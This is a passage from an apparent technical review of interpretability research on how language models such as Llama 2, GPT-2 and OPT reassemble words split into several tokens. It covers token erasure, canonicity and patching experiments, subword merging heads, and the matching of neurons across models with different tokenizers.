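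Kaplan and colleagues repeated the main tests on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi-6B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. In all three, the rates rose over the early layers, peaked and then declined. Llama 3 and Mistral did better than Llama 2 on typos and multi-token words. The exact rates are hard to compare because each tokenizer splits a different set of words. Llama 3's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so the words it still splits are probably rarer on average, which makes the model's higher rate more notable.

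### What happens to the fragments

If a vector comes to represent a whole word, the information about its separate tokens might fade. Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with linear probes, which are classifiers that use weighted sums of a vector's entries. For each layer, they trained probes to identify the three previous tokens, the current one and the next one.

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n|ort|he|astern". At the last token of words split this way, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. Accuracy also dropped at the last token of names such as "Star Wars", but less so at their first and middle tokens. When a name was a single token, the probes could still identify the token before it almost perfectly, so the drop is not a general loss of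 information about neighbouring tokens.

Feucht and colleagues turned this pattern into a score for any sequence of n tokens. At each position, they measured how much the probe's probability for each of the two preceding tokens fell between layer 1 and layer 9. They also measured how much the last position's probability for its own token fell. The score is then:

ψ = (sum of drops for tokens inside the sequence − sum of drops for tokens outside it) ÷ (1 + 2n).

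For "Cal|g|ary", this involves seven drops. Four count in favour of treating the sequence as a unit: the drops at "ary" for "ary", "g" and "Cal", and the drop at "g" for "Cal". The other three are for tokens before "Calgary" and count against it. If the researchers scored only "g|ary", the loss of "Cal" would lower the score, so the formula favours complete words.

In practice, the score finds very few multi-token words. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered 1,808 sequences from Llama 2, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. These included only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, it recovered 892 sequences, of which about 5% were multi-token words or names. Many of the others were phrases like "gold medalists" or "by per capita income". Feucht and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary leads the model to form larger units. The score may instead work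 less well for Llama 3, and they acknowledge that they have no independent list of a model's internal units to check it against.

Token erasure can be consistent with the Patchscopes results, in which Llama 2 wrote out the tokens of a word from a single vector. A linear probe may no longer find "ort" in the vector for "northeastern", but if that vector identifies the word, the model can still derive the tokens from what it learned about writing that word. A fall in the probe's accuracy shows only that the information is no longer available in a simple form.

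### The vocabularies behind these findings

| Finding | Models | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons for "Trending" and "stragglers" | Anthropic's SoLU models | Unpublished, probably 65,536 tokens |
| Neurons for compounds | Pythia | GPT-NeoX's |
| Whole-word vectors at the last token | Llama 2 7B | LLaMA's, 32,000 tokens |
| Similar curves for whole-word vectors | Llama 3 8B | Extended copy of GPT-4's |
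| Similar curves for whole-word vectors | Mistral 7B | Probably its own, though accounts differ |
| Similar curves for whole-word vectors | Yi-6B | Its own, 64,000 tokens |
| Token erasure | Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B | LLaMA's and the extended copy of GPT-4's |

Kaplan and colleagues found similar behaviour with at least three different vocabularies, so detokenization is unlikely to depend on one particular list of tokens. But their four models are similar in other ways, since all have nearly the same architecture, with rotary encoding, and use BPE tokenizers. The similar curves also don't establish that the models use similar components, because different mechanisms could produce a whole-word vector at about the same depth.

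### Where the definition is hard to apply

Recognising "Star Wars" falls outside the narrow definition because the name consists of two whole words. But the fragments of names and of split words fade in similar ways, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that the early layers process both similarly. Some names require both kinds of joining. In "E|iff|el Tower", the network has to assemble "Eiffel" before or while joining it to "Tower".

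The distinction is still useful for comparing tokenizers. Nearly all tokenizers separate "Star" from "Wars", so finding that two models process that name similarly reveals little about the effect of sharing a vocabulary. Tokenizers differ much more in where they split "northeastern".

If a network turns the typo "de|vel|oment" into a vector for "development", it has joined the fragments and also corrected an error, which is evidence that detokenization tolerates some damage to its input. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model could represent "develoment" accurately as an unfamiliar string without connecting it to the correct spelling. The 40% success rate for typos therefore does not mean that detokenization failed in the other 60% of cases.

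Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the words Llama 2 never repeated in the Patchscopes test may be missing from the model's internal lexicon. However, the test requires the model to assemble a word, accept the resulting vector in a new prompt and write the word out, and it could fail at any of these steps. Busigin and Pinter note a similar limit to their own measure, since a representation that differs from the expected one might still work for later layers.

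The share of words recovered also depends heavily on the text. When Kaplan and colleagues looked for words to add to Llama 2's vocabulary, they recovered 72.9% of the candidates from English Wikipedia, 58.3% from biomedical abstracts and only 16.0% from Arabic Wikipedia. This fits their view that the model assembles words that were common in its training text, which was mostly English. But Arabic words also tend to take more tokens, which makes them harder both to assemble and to write out again.

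A model can also assemble only part of a word. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to build up a representation of a word's beginning step by step before they represent the whole word. A model that fails on a rare word may therefore still have joined its first few fragments, and a test that checks only for the complete word would miss this.

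## How a word is assembled: attention carries, the MLP composes

Recovering a whole word from a vector does not show which parts of the network put it there. Two studies have looked for those parts in models with different vocabularies. Busigin and Pinter copied and removed activations in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) analyzed the weights of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. In both models, attention in the early layers connects a word's last token to the tokens before it. In Llama 2, the MLP then combines attention's output with the last token's own vector.

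Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the second of Llama 2's 32 layers.

### Scoring a split word

Busigin and Pinter collected 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and ran the model on each word both intact and split. Their score, canonicity, compares the residual stream in the two runs:

canonicity = (s · w) ÷ (|s| × |w|).

Here s is the vector at the split word's last subword, and w is the vector at the intact word. Both come from layer 30, the second-to-last layer, because the final layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between s and w, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

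Canonicity closely tracks whether the model predicts the same next token after a split word as after the intact word. The most likely next token matched in 78% of cases for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity (0.97 on average), but in only 24% for the lowest fifth. The lowest fifth still averaged 0.65, so a score well above zero can mean that the model has largely failed to assemble the word.

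The same word can score high or low depending on where the cut falls:

| Word | Split into | Canonicity | Most likely next token | Next token after the intact word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | "sh" + "own" | 0.96 | "in" | "in" |
| shown | "show" + "n" | 0.29 | "ights" | "in" |
| cried | "c" + "ried" | 0.92 | "out" | "out" |
| cried | "cr" + "ied" | 0.29 | "ie" | "out" |
| gender | "g" + "ender" | 0.98 | a comma | a comma |
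| gender | "ge" + "nder" | 0.36 | "8" | a comma |

After "show|n", the model predicts "ights", as though the "n" had begun "nights". "Advance|d" failed in the same way, while "ad|vanced" worked well.

The more natural-looking split may fail because the tokenizer normally turns "advanced" into one token. Llama 2's training data would therefore rarely have contained "advance" followed by a separate "d" that completed the word. Where the two tokens did occur together, the "d" probably began something else, as in a web address without spaces. The pair "ad" and "vanced" is just as unusual, but "vanced" fits very few words other than "advanced", while "d" fits thousands.

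### Pairs that share one token

To separate attention's role from the MLP's, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of split words that share one token. In each pair, the model reconstructs one word well and the other badly, with canonicity scores at least 0.30 apart.

Some pairs have the same ending, such as "po|or" (0.91) and "err|or" (0.48). The vector at "or" is identical in both runs until attention brings in information about "po" or "err", so any difference between the runs must originate in attention.

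Other pairs have the same beginning, such as "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Llama 2 processes text from left to right, so the vector at "fo" is the same in both runs at every layer, and attention has the same material to carry forward. The heads could still give it different weights, because "lder" and "od" produce different queries. Busigin and Pinter therefore compared the layer 1 attention outputs and found an average cosine similarity of 0.95 within these pairs, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens. Since the outputs are nearly the same within a pair, the outcome has to depend mainly on what happens to the last token's own vector.

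The experiments copy an activation at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. The score is the share of the gap that this closes:

gap closed = (patched − failed) ÷ (successful − failed).

For the same-ending pairs, the average similarity to the intact form of the successful word, such as "poor", was 0.44 in the failed run, 0.69 after copying the layer 1 attention output, and 0.91 in the successful run. The copy therefore closed 0.25 of the 0.47 gap, or 53%.

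### What happens at layer 1

No other single component closed as much of the gap in same-ending pairs. Copying the output of layer 0's attention heads had no effect, and attention in later layers contributed little. Copying MLP outputs closed less of the gap, peaking at 28% at layer 2.

In same-beginning pairs, copying the layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. In the reverse experiment, putting the attention output from a failed run into a successful one lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.92.

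The two 53% figures come from different sets of words and are not shares of one total. The MLP figure is also harder to interpret, because copying the MLP output from "fo|lder" into "fo|od" transfers information about "lder" as well as any combination of "fo" and "lder". Part of the improvement could therefore come from the last token alone. The 28% in same-ending pairs is better evidence for composition, because both words have the same last token and the MLP output must depend on the earlier one.

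The copied activations also change what the model predicts. In same-ending pairs, the attention patch raised agreement with the intact word's most likely next token from 3.5% to 27.6%, while an attention output from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%. Agreement was 60.4% for the successful splits. The MLP patch in same-beginning pairs had a similar effect.

The same layer 1 attention patch had little effect on ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat" (6.2%, compared with 50.8% for split words). Two separate words have no single-token form, so for this comparison Busigin and Pinter measured similarity to the successful run's own layer 30 vector. Because the target changed, the figure for split words is 50.8% rather than 53%.

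### Three heads and a weak signal

Most of the attention effect comes from three of the 32 heads in layer 1. Copying the output of head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and copying the outputs of heads 24 and 28 closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, well above the sum of 24%, so the heads reinforce one another.

Almost the whole effect comes from the heads' value vectors, which hold the content that attention copies from the first token. Swapping queries, keys or attention weights between the runs changed very little. But these inputs contained only a start marker and two fragments, so the heads had few tokens to attend to. In ordinary text, they also have to find the right earlier token among hundreds.

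The heads' output is far from a finished word, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the embedding of the intact word. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the alignment is small but larger than chance would normally produce. Its strength correlates moderately (0.52) with successful assembly. But the heads write nearly the same vector at "lder" as at "od", even though one word is assembled successfully and the other is not. The vector therefore identifies the earlier token and does not indicate whether assembly will succeed.

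When Busigin and Pinter set the layer 1 MLP output to zero at the last token, average canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP. Removing the layer 0 MLP output caused a similar drop, even though copying it between runs with the same ending had no effect. Layer 0 may prepare each fragment separately before layer 1 joins them. Beyond layer 3, removing any one MLP output left canonicity above 0.93.

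If the early layers determine the outcome, success should be predictable from them. Busigin and Pinter averaged the layer 2 vectors of the most successful fifth of splits and of the least successful fifth, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They scored other splits by how far each one's vector lay along it. For isolated words, the scores had an AUROC of 0.94, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (guessing gives 0.5). A direction fitted to words inside Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97, and the direction from isolated words reached 0.91 on new words in sentences. Leaving out the middle three-fifths of splits makes the task easier, so these figures would probably be lower for ordinary cases.

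### Relays in longer words

Busigin and Pinter also split words into as many as six tokens. One pair was "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion", which differ only in the first token. For each length, they copied the whole residual stream at the last token and recorded the first layer at which the copy closed 80% of the gap. This was layer 2 for words of two tokens, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The third token therefore adds about three layers, while each further token adds less than one on average.

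The distance information has to travel matters as well as the length of the word. When three-token words differed only in the middle token, the model needed only until layer 3 because that distance was shorter.

The last token can attend directly to the first, but some of the information also passes through the tokens in between. To measure this, Busigin and Pinter ran the model on the successful word and replaced the vectors at its middle positions with those from the failed word. In the example, both words have "ic" and "ipa" in the middle, so any damage must come from lost information about the first token, "ant" or "part". Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, and the next position took over about one layer later.

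Replacing all the middle positions at layer 2 lowered canonicity by 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In the five-token words, the loss was 1.6 times the sum of the losses from replacing each position alone, so when one relay fails, the others can partly compensate. Such parallel routes may explain why a sixth token adds so little depth.

### How GPT-2 finds the previous fragment

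Kamoda and colleagues did not run GPT-2 on chosen words to find its joining heads. They rewrote the formula for the first layer's attention scores, which determine how much of each earlier token a head copies. GPT-2 has learned absolute positions, so the vector that enters this layer is the sum of a token embedding e and a position vector p. Layer normalization then divides it by σ, the standard deviation of its entries. The score that a head at position i gives to position j is

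score = xᵢWxⱼ + bxⱼ, where xᵢ = (eᵢ + pᵢ) ÷ σᵢ.

The matrix W combines the head's query and key weights, and b comes from a constant in the query. Terms that depend only on the current token raise every score equally, so they have no effect on the attention weights and the researchers could leave them out. Multiplying out the rest gives six terms:

score = (eᵢWeⱼ + pᵢWpⱼ + eᵢWpⱼ + pᵢWeⱼ) ÷ (σᵢσⱼ) + (beⱼ + bpⱼ) ÷ σⱼ.

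| Term | Depends on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| eᵢWeⱼ | Both tokens | In joining heads, favours tokens that belong before the current one |
| pᵢWpⱼ | Both positions | Rises and falls in waves, but is high for nearby positions |
| bpⱼ | The earlier position | Generally rises along the text, which favours recent tokens |
| beⱼ | The earlier token | Favours rare tokens, especially in head 7 |
| eᵢWpⱼ and pᵢWeⱼ | One token and one position | Contribute less |

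The term eᵢWeⱼ measures the affinity between two tokens, regardless of their positions. Kamoda and colleagues took "tarian" as the current token and calculated its affinity with all 50,257 vocabulary tokens. In head 4, "Liber" scored highest, followed by "Liber" with a leading space. For "iens", the beginnings of "sapiens" and "Aliens" scored highest in head 7.

Affinity alone would not distinguish the "Liber" immediately before "tarian" from another "Liber" 300 tokens earlier, but the position terms favour the nearer one. In a check on real web text, head 7 concentrated on the nearest tokens, as expected from its weights.

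They also tested how well each head's affinities matched frequent pairs of neighbouring tokens in web text. Head 7 had the highest AUROC at 0.88, followed by heads 11 and 6 at 0.81 and 0.79. Head 4, which found "Liber", reached only 0.69. A high score means that a head has learned which tokens commonly go together, and these include far more than word fragments. Head 7, for example, also links "Jackson" to "Michael" and "chloride" to "aluminum".

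"Libertarian" also appears in the work of Elhage and colleagues, whose tokenizer split it as "Libert|arian", according to Kamoda and colleagues. Two networks that received the word in different pieces thus both developed components for joining it. If GPT-2's tokenizer splits the same string as "Liber|tarian", Anthropic's vocabulary probably wasn't an extended copy of GPT-2's, because merges added to the end of GPT-2's list could join those two pieces but not move the split.

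### When a head should leave a word alone

The GPT-2 analysis explains which token a head attends to, but not what the head copies or how the MLP uses it. Busigin and Pinter found both steps in two larger GPT-2 models, although they take more layers there. Kamoda and colleagues leave open why the mechanism does not join every token to its neighbour. In "the cat", for example, "cat" is already a complete word, so something has to stop the mechanism from joining it to "the".

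Some heads in Llama 2 do selectively carry information between fragments of the same word. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) traced how much each component contributed to the residual stream on 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text. It defines a subword merging head by two conditions, each of which must hold in at least 70% of cases. At later fragments of a word, more than half of the head's influence must come from earlier fragments of the same word. At the first fragment, the head must contribute almost nothing. Llama 2 has several such heads in its lower layers, where they are among the most important heads. Heads 24, 27 and 28 may be among them, but the study does not list the merging heads by number.

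A head could separate word fragments from new words simply by learning to respond mainly to tokens that don't start with a space. The token "tarian" has no leading space, so it usually continues a word, while the normal token for "cat" in running text includes one. This would not explain how head 7 joins "Michael" to "Jackson".

Kaplan and colleagues observed a similar pattern in natural text. They measured attention in Llama 2 for 5,571 words that its tokenizer splits into two tokens. The second token attended strongly to the first in the earliest two or three layers, and then the weight fell by up to about 90%. Single-token words attended less to the token before them at first, but more in later layers. This timing is consistent with the network joining the fragments early and relying on them much less as separate tokens afterwards.

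### Does the MLP retrieve words or compute them?

Both teams that studied Llama 2 agree that attention gathers a word's fragments and that the MLP's processing of them is essential. Kaplan and colleagues think the MLP retrieves a stored representation of the word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter think it computes the word by a continuous transformation rather than a discrete lookup.

The idea of retrieval comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats each neuron as a memory cell. The cell has a key k, which responds to a pattern in the input, and a value v, which the neuron adds to the output:

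MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

On this view, the fragments of "poor" would activate keys whose values add up to a vector for "poor".

Kaplan and colleagues looked for such vectors by comparing MLP outputs with the embeddings of intact words. In their experiment with typos, the intended word was the closest match to the MLP output in at least one layer for 70% of words. The match usually appeared a few layers before the word became recognisable in the residual stream, which suggests that the MLP supplied it.

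They then split words such as "eating" into a stem and an ending and removed only the MLP outputs that matched the whole word. The share of words they could recover from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random outputs made little difference. Part of that drop is almost guaranteed by the test, which removes vectors that resemble the word and then measures resemblance to it. The fall in correct answers about capital cities avoids this problem because it measures what the model does with the word.

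Busigin and Pinter tested the lookup idea by multiplying the layer 1 MLP output by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, then declined. They found no threshold or sudden step and concluded that the MLP does not retrieve words from discrete memory cells.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because even a perfect lookup could produce a smooth curve. Suppose that an MLP retrieves exactly the right word vector, that the residual stream is perpendicular to it, and that both have the same length. If the output is scaled by α, the cosine similarity between their sum and the word vector is

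α ÷ √(1 + α²).

This gives 0 at α = 0, 0.45 at α = 0.5, and 0.71 at α = 1. The similarity changes gradually even though the lookup is all or nothing, because α changes how much of the retrieved vector the network adds, not which vector the MLP retrieves. The smooth curve suggests that later layers have no sharp threshold for accepting the word.

A better test would gradually replace the attention signal from "po" with the one from "err" in the MLP's input at "or" and measure the MLP's output there. A sudden jump from "poor" to "error" would support a discrete lookup, while a steady change would support continuous composition.

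The two accounts are also closer than the words "retrieval" and "composition" suggest. Kaplan and colleagues describe a soft lexicon that combines several vectors and can store a word in more than one layer, and they distinguish it from a key-value dictionary. The memory cells in the formula also have graded activations, so a network can blend many of them. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) found a similar mixture of discrete selection and continuous adjustment in the smallest GPT-2. Whether neurons were on or off predicted which tokens needed nonlinear processing with roughly 79% accuracy, about the same as their exact activations. But the exact activations carried much more information about the size of the MLP's correction. The study concerns MLPs in general, so it shows only that the two can coexist.

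Some of what the network stores must be specific to particular words. A general rule could turn "eat" and "ing" into "eating", but the meanings of "po" and "or" do not predict "poor". Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested how well a general rule works. They ran the two pieces of a word through a model separately, added the resulting vectors, and applied a single rotation fitted to other words. They then checked whether the intact word's vector was the closest one to the result.

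This worked well in Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, but poorly in Llama 3 and 3.1, where it had moderate success only at the embedding layer. It also worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for roots such as "limit". When the Llama models processed both pieces together, the sum matched the intact word well in the middle layers. Peng and colleagues suggest that these models may rely more on memorization. However, that sum includes the last token's vector, which may already represent the whole word by those layers, so the match would improve whether the model retrieved the word or composed it.

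The Llama 2 results also differ on where the MLP matters. Kaplan and colleagues first see its role around layers 3 and 4, while Busigin and Pinter find little effect from removing any single MLP output after layer 3. The methods could explain this difference. Kaplan and colleagues removed outputs from the one or two layers that matched each word, which can vary between words. Removing the same layer's output for every word would dilute such effects. Canonicity also measures the vector near the end of the network, after other layers have had a chance to compensate for the removal. Layer 1 may make a rough version of the word that later MLPs bring closer to the stored form.

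### Words that are always split

Canonicity requires an intact version of the word for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter could test only words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. This excludes rare words, technical terms and many names, which always reach the model in pieces and for which detokenization matters most.

The mechanism might work differently for words that have no single token. Llama 2 has learned much about "poor" from its single token and can reuse it when the word is split as "po|or", which would have been rare in training. It has no single token for "northeastern" and had to learn the word from its fragments. But those fragments appeared together in training every time the tokenizer split the word that way, which may make them easier to combine than the fragments of an artificial split.

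The attention measurements by Kaplan and colleagues and in *Information Flow Routes* do cover naturally split words, and they support the first half of the mechanism. Neither shows that the layer 1 MLP composes these words as it does "poor" and "folder". Testing this would need a different standard of success, such as whether the model answers questions about the word correctly after researchers copy or remove the MLP output.

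## What counts as the same mechanism in two models

In both Llama 2 and GPT-2, attention in the early layers connects the fragments of a word, but this does not show how closely the two models resemble each other. They might contain individual neurons that fire on the same inputs, or they might only arrive at similar vectors by different routes. Two models can match at any of four levels:

| Level | What the two models have in common | Test |
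|---|---|---|
| Same neuron | A neuron in each model that fires on the same inputs | Correlate the activations over a large text |
| Same kind of component | A head or neuron in each model with the same job, such as joining subwords | Apply one fixed definition to both models |
| Same procedure | The same steps in the same order: attention carries information from earlier fragments, then the MLP composes the word | Copy or remove activations layer by layer |
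| Same outcome | A word-level vector at the last-subword position | Compare it with the vector of the intact word, for example by canonicity |

The levels run from strict to loose, and a match at a loose level is little evidence of a match at a stricter one. A strict match does not guarantee a looser one, because two neurons can fire on the same inputs and still add different vectors to the residual stream.

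Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) make similar distinctions in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asking whether two models give the same predictions, use the same steps, represent the same information, or contain individual components with the same specialized role. Identical predictions are a weaker requirement than any in the table, since a model could in principle predict well without forming a word-level vector.

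### Same procedure, different layers

GPT-J and GPT-Neo both use GPT-2's vocabulary and were trained on the Pile. Busigin and Pinter found that both models assemble words by the same procedure. But the two models use different components to carry it out.

To locate word assembly, Busigin and Pinter used pairs of split words with the same ending, like "po|or" and "err|or". They copied the residual stream at the last token after layer 1 (the second layer) from the successful run into the failed one. This closed 82.8% of the gap between the runs in GPT-J but only 4.0% in GPT-Neo, which did not pass 80% until layer 5. GPT-J therefore completes most of the assembly of a two-token word by the end of its second layer, when GPT-Neo has completed very little.

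The components in GPT-Neo's first two layers therefore cannot have the same role as their counterparts in GPT-J. This experiment does not rule out the same kind of joining head in a later layer of GPT-Neo. The percentages also refer to gaps of different sizes, because the two words in a pair had to differ in canonicity by at least 0.15 for GPT-J but only 0.05 for GPT-Neo, though this can hardly explain such a large contrast. The models also differ in size and positional encoding, so a common vocabulary and corpus do not determine where in the network the procedure takes place.

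### Neurons that recur when only the random seed differs

Individual neurons rarely match, even between nearly identical models. Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 medium that shared an architecture, vocabulary and training text and differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values for training.

The researchers ran all five replicas on 100 million tokens from the Pile. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one, they calculated the Pearson correlation with every neuron in the other four and kept the best match in each. The correlation is 1 if two neurons' activations rise and fall together from token to token, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

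With so many candidates, even an unremarkable neuron will find a fairly good match. The researchers therefore repeated the search after a random rotation, which replaces each neuron in a layer with a random mixture of all the neurons in that layer. The rotated layer contains nearly the same information, but no longer in individual neurons. Their score is the difference between the two searches:

excess correlation = average best match − average best match after rotation.

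Suppose a neuron's correlations with its best matches in the other replicas average 0.85 before rotation and 0.25 after. Its excess correlation is the difference, 0.60. A second neuron, with averages of 0.65 and 0.25, has an excess correlation of 0.40. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, so only the first would qualify, even though the second clearly has similar neurons in the other replicas. They acknowledge that there is no principled threshold.

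In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons passed, or 1.27% of the total (the paper gives 1.23%). The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. So even with the same vocabulary, data and architecture, about 98.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium and 96% of those in GPT-2 small did not recur.

A shared vocabulary is therefore far from enough to give two models the same neurons. The result is also a baseline for comparing models with different vocabularies. If two models with different tokenizers shared only 1% of their neurons by this measure, that would not be evidence that the tokenizer matters, because the GPT-2 medium replicas shared hardly any more with identical tokenizers.

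A mechanism may recur in another model even when its individual neurons do not. Several neurons can represent something jointly, as three neurons in Pythia did for "social security", and another model may distribute the same representation across its neurons differently. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does.

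### What the recurring neurons respond to

Most universal neurons fire rarely but strongly, and they usually have a clear interpretation. They also tend to recur in every replica. For these neurons, the best and worst of the four matches differed by only 0.105 on average.

The researchers wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort the neurons into families. Each test used a yes-or-no label, such as whether a token contains a digit, and measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activations the label explained.

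The most common family is single-token neurons, which fire almost exclusively on one word or word fragment. Most are in the first two layers. Some respond differently to a string depending on whether it is a complete word, the start of a longer word or the middle of one. A subgroup, the alphabet neurons, responds most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Previous-token neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6, respond to the token before the current one, for instance when that token contains a comma.

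None of these families assembles words. The neuron that Elhage and colleagues found for "Trend|ing" depended on two tokens at once. The automatic tests could easily have missed such neurons, because their token labels described the current token or the previous one, but not the combination.

### Why the comparison needs identical tokens

A token-by-token correlation only makes sense if the tokens at each position are the same in both models. In "The Bolshevik doctor", "doctor" is the third token for GPT-2 but the sixth for GPT-NeoX-20B, whose tokenizer splits "Bolshevik" into four pieces. After that word, the comparison would pair unrelated positions, and even two neurons that responded only to "doctor" would appear to have nothing in common.

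Models with the same tokenizer are therefore much easier to compare. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applied the 0.5 threshold to five GPT-2 models at several points in their training. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared token embeddings only within each of the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Its method measures how similar 20,000 tokens are to one another in each model and correlates the results between two models, so both vocabularies must contain all of those tokens.

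This convenience makes recurrence harder to explain. If two models with the same vocabulary have matching neurons, the shared vocabulary may be the reason, but comparing the two models can't establish whether it is.

### Matching neurons across tokenizers

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched neurons in models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. Every direct comparison was between models with different vocabularies. To align them, the researchers kept only the token boundaries that both tokenizers share and averaged each neuron's activations between those boundaries.

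Suppose one tokenizer splits "lower" into "low|er" and another splits it into "l|ower". They share only the boundaries at the start and end of the word, so each neuron gets a single value for "lower". This value is the neuron's average activation over "low" and "er" in the first model, and over "l" and "ower" in the second.

Dravid and colleagues counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most highly correlated neuron in the opposite model. To estimate how many pairs would match by chance, they shuffled the text positions in one model and found only about 20 to 100 matches. Without shuffling, larger models had more matches, but according to the fitted curves, models with ten times as many neurons have only roughly three to five times as many matches.

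Some neurons thus match at the strictest level even between models with different vocabularies. However, two neurons can be each other's best match with only a moderate correlation, so these counts are not comparable with the 1.27% in GPT-2 medium. The matches also include neurons unrelated to word assembly, such as one in Pythia-6.9B that picked out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages almost perfectly.

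The averaging probably makes word-joining neurons harder to match. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "hematopoietic" into six pieces, while Pythia's keeps it whole. If a GPT-2 neuron had an activation of 6 on the last piece and 0 on the others, its average would be only 1. Averaging also removes the difference between a neuron that fires on the first piece and one that fires on the last.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses the last token instead of an average. It compares features, which are directions in a model's activations that a separately trained network picks out, rather than individual neurons. Its alignment program searches both lists of tokens for the shortest stretches that contain the same text. If one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole and another splits it into "198" and "9", the program compares the activation at "1989" with the one at "9". It aligned 992 of 1,000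 text samples for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

*SharedSAE* (2026) extends this alignment to Qwen3, Llama, OLMo 2 and Gemma at once. A stretch of text now has to end at a token boundary in all four models, and long numbers can fail this requirement. Qwen3 and Gemma use a separate token for each digit, so a number with more digits than the program's maximum number of tokens never produces a match.

For studying detokenization, a word's last token is a better choice than an average over its tokens, because a left-to-right model has seen the whole word by then. This alignment would compare GPT-2's vector at the last piece of "hematopoietic" directly with Pythia's vector for the intact word. Testing only words that two tokenizers split differently would therefore be a direct way to look for shared word-joining features.

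### Subword merging heads

The subword merging heads that *Information Flow Routes* found in Llama 2 are an example of matching by kind of component. These heads are defined only by what they do with the fragments of a word, so researchers can apply the definition to a transformer with any vocabulary. It excludes previous-token heads, which draw on the preceding token even when it belongs to a different word.

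*Information Flow Routes* traces merging heads back to the machine-translation models in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019). Those models used BPE with 32,000 merges and shared segmentation across the two languages in each pair. Their encoders, which process the source sentence, had six layers with eight heads each. The heads in both studies fit the same description, but the earlier study identified them by their attention weights, whereas *Information Flow Routes* measured how much each token contributed to a head's output.

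The result also depends on how narrowly researchers define the kind of mechanism. Kamoda and colleagues found that head 7 in GPT-2's first layer links "Jackson" to "Michael" as well as linking word fragments. This head would probably not meet the definition of a merging head, which should do almost nothing at "Jackson" because it is a new word. Under a broader definition, such as a head that connects tokens that often occur together, it could be the same kind of head as Llama 2's merging heads.

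### Token and n-gram neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The MLPs in these models turn negative values into exact zeros, so a neuron is either active or silent at each token. The researchers defined a token detector as a neuron that responds to at most five tokens. The neuron must fire at least 95% of the time when one of these tokens occurs, and the tokens together must account for at least 95% of its activations.

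The largest model has 5,351 such neurons, which cover more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of its vocabulary. Many respond to variants of one word. For example, one neuron detects "school", "School", " schools" and the fragment "chool". Each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it do not.

More than 80% of the token detectors also add a vector that points away from the tokens they detect, which removes information about the current token. Such neurons might contribute to the token erasure that Feucht and colleagues observed in Llama 2, but confirming this would require a test in that model.

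Voita and colleagues found similar patterns for n-grams, here sequences of two or three tokens. Neurons that detect these sequences are closer to detokenization than the token detectors are, although the tokens in a sequence need not belong to one word.

The token detectors in OPT and the single-token neurons in GPT-2 are the same kind of component. Neither study matched individual neurons between the two model families, so neither shows that any of them are the same neuron. The studies also used different tests to identify this kind of component. The OPT test relies on exact zeros, which the smoother activation function in GPT-2's MLPs rarely produces, and Gurnee and colleagues measured explained variation instead.

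### When two sightings count as two

GPT-2 and OPT both have single-token neurons, but Meta trained OPT with GPT-2's tokenizer, so both sets of neurons respond to tokens from the same vocabulary. If that vocabulary is responsible for the neurons, they have the same cause in both models and are not two separate pieces of evidence that language models generally develop such neurons.

Finding a mechanism in two models counts as two separate observations only if neither model took the mechanism's proposed cause from the other or from a common source. The count therefore depends on the explanation being tested. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B have different vocabularies but the same training text, so a mechanism found in both would count twice when testing whether the vocabulary produces it, but only once when testing whether the training text does. A model made by further training another model does not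 count separately from it in either test, because it inherits the other's trained components.

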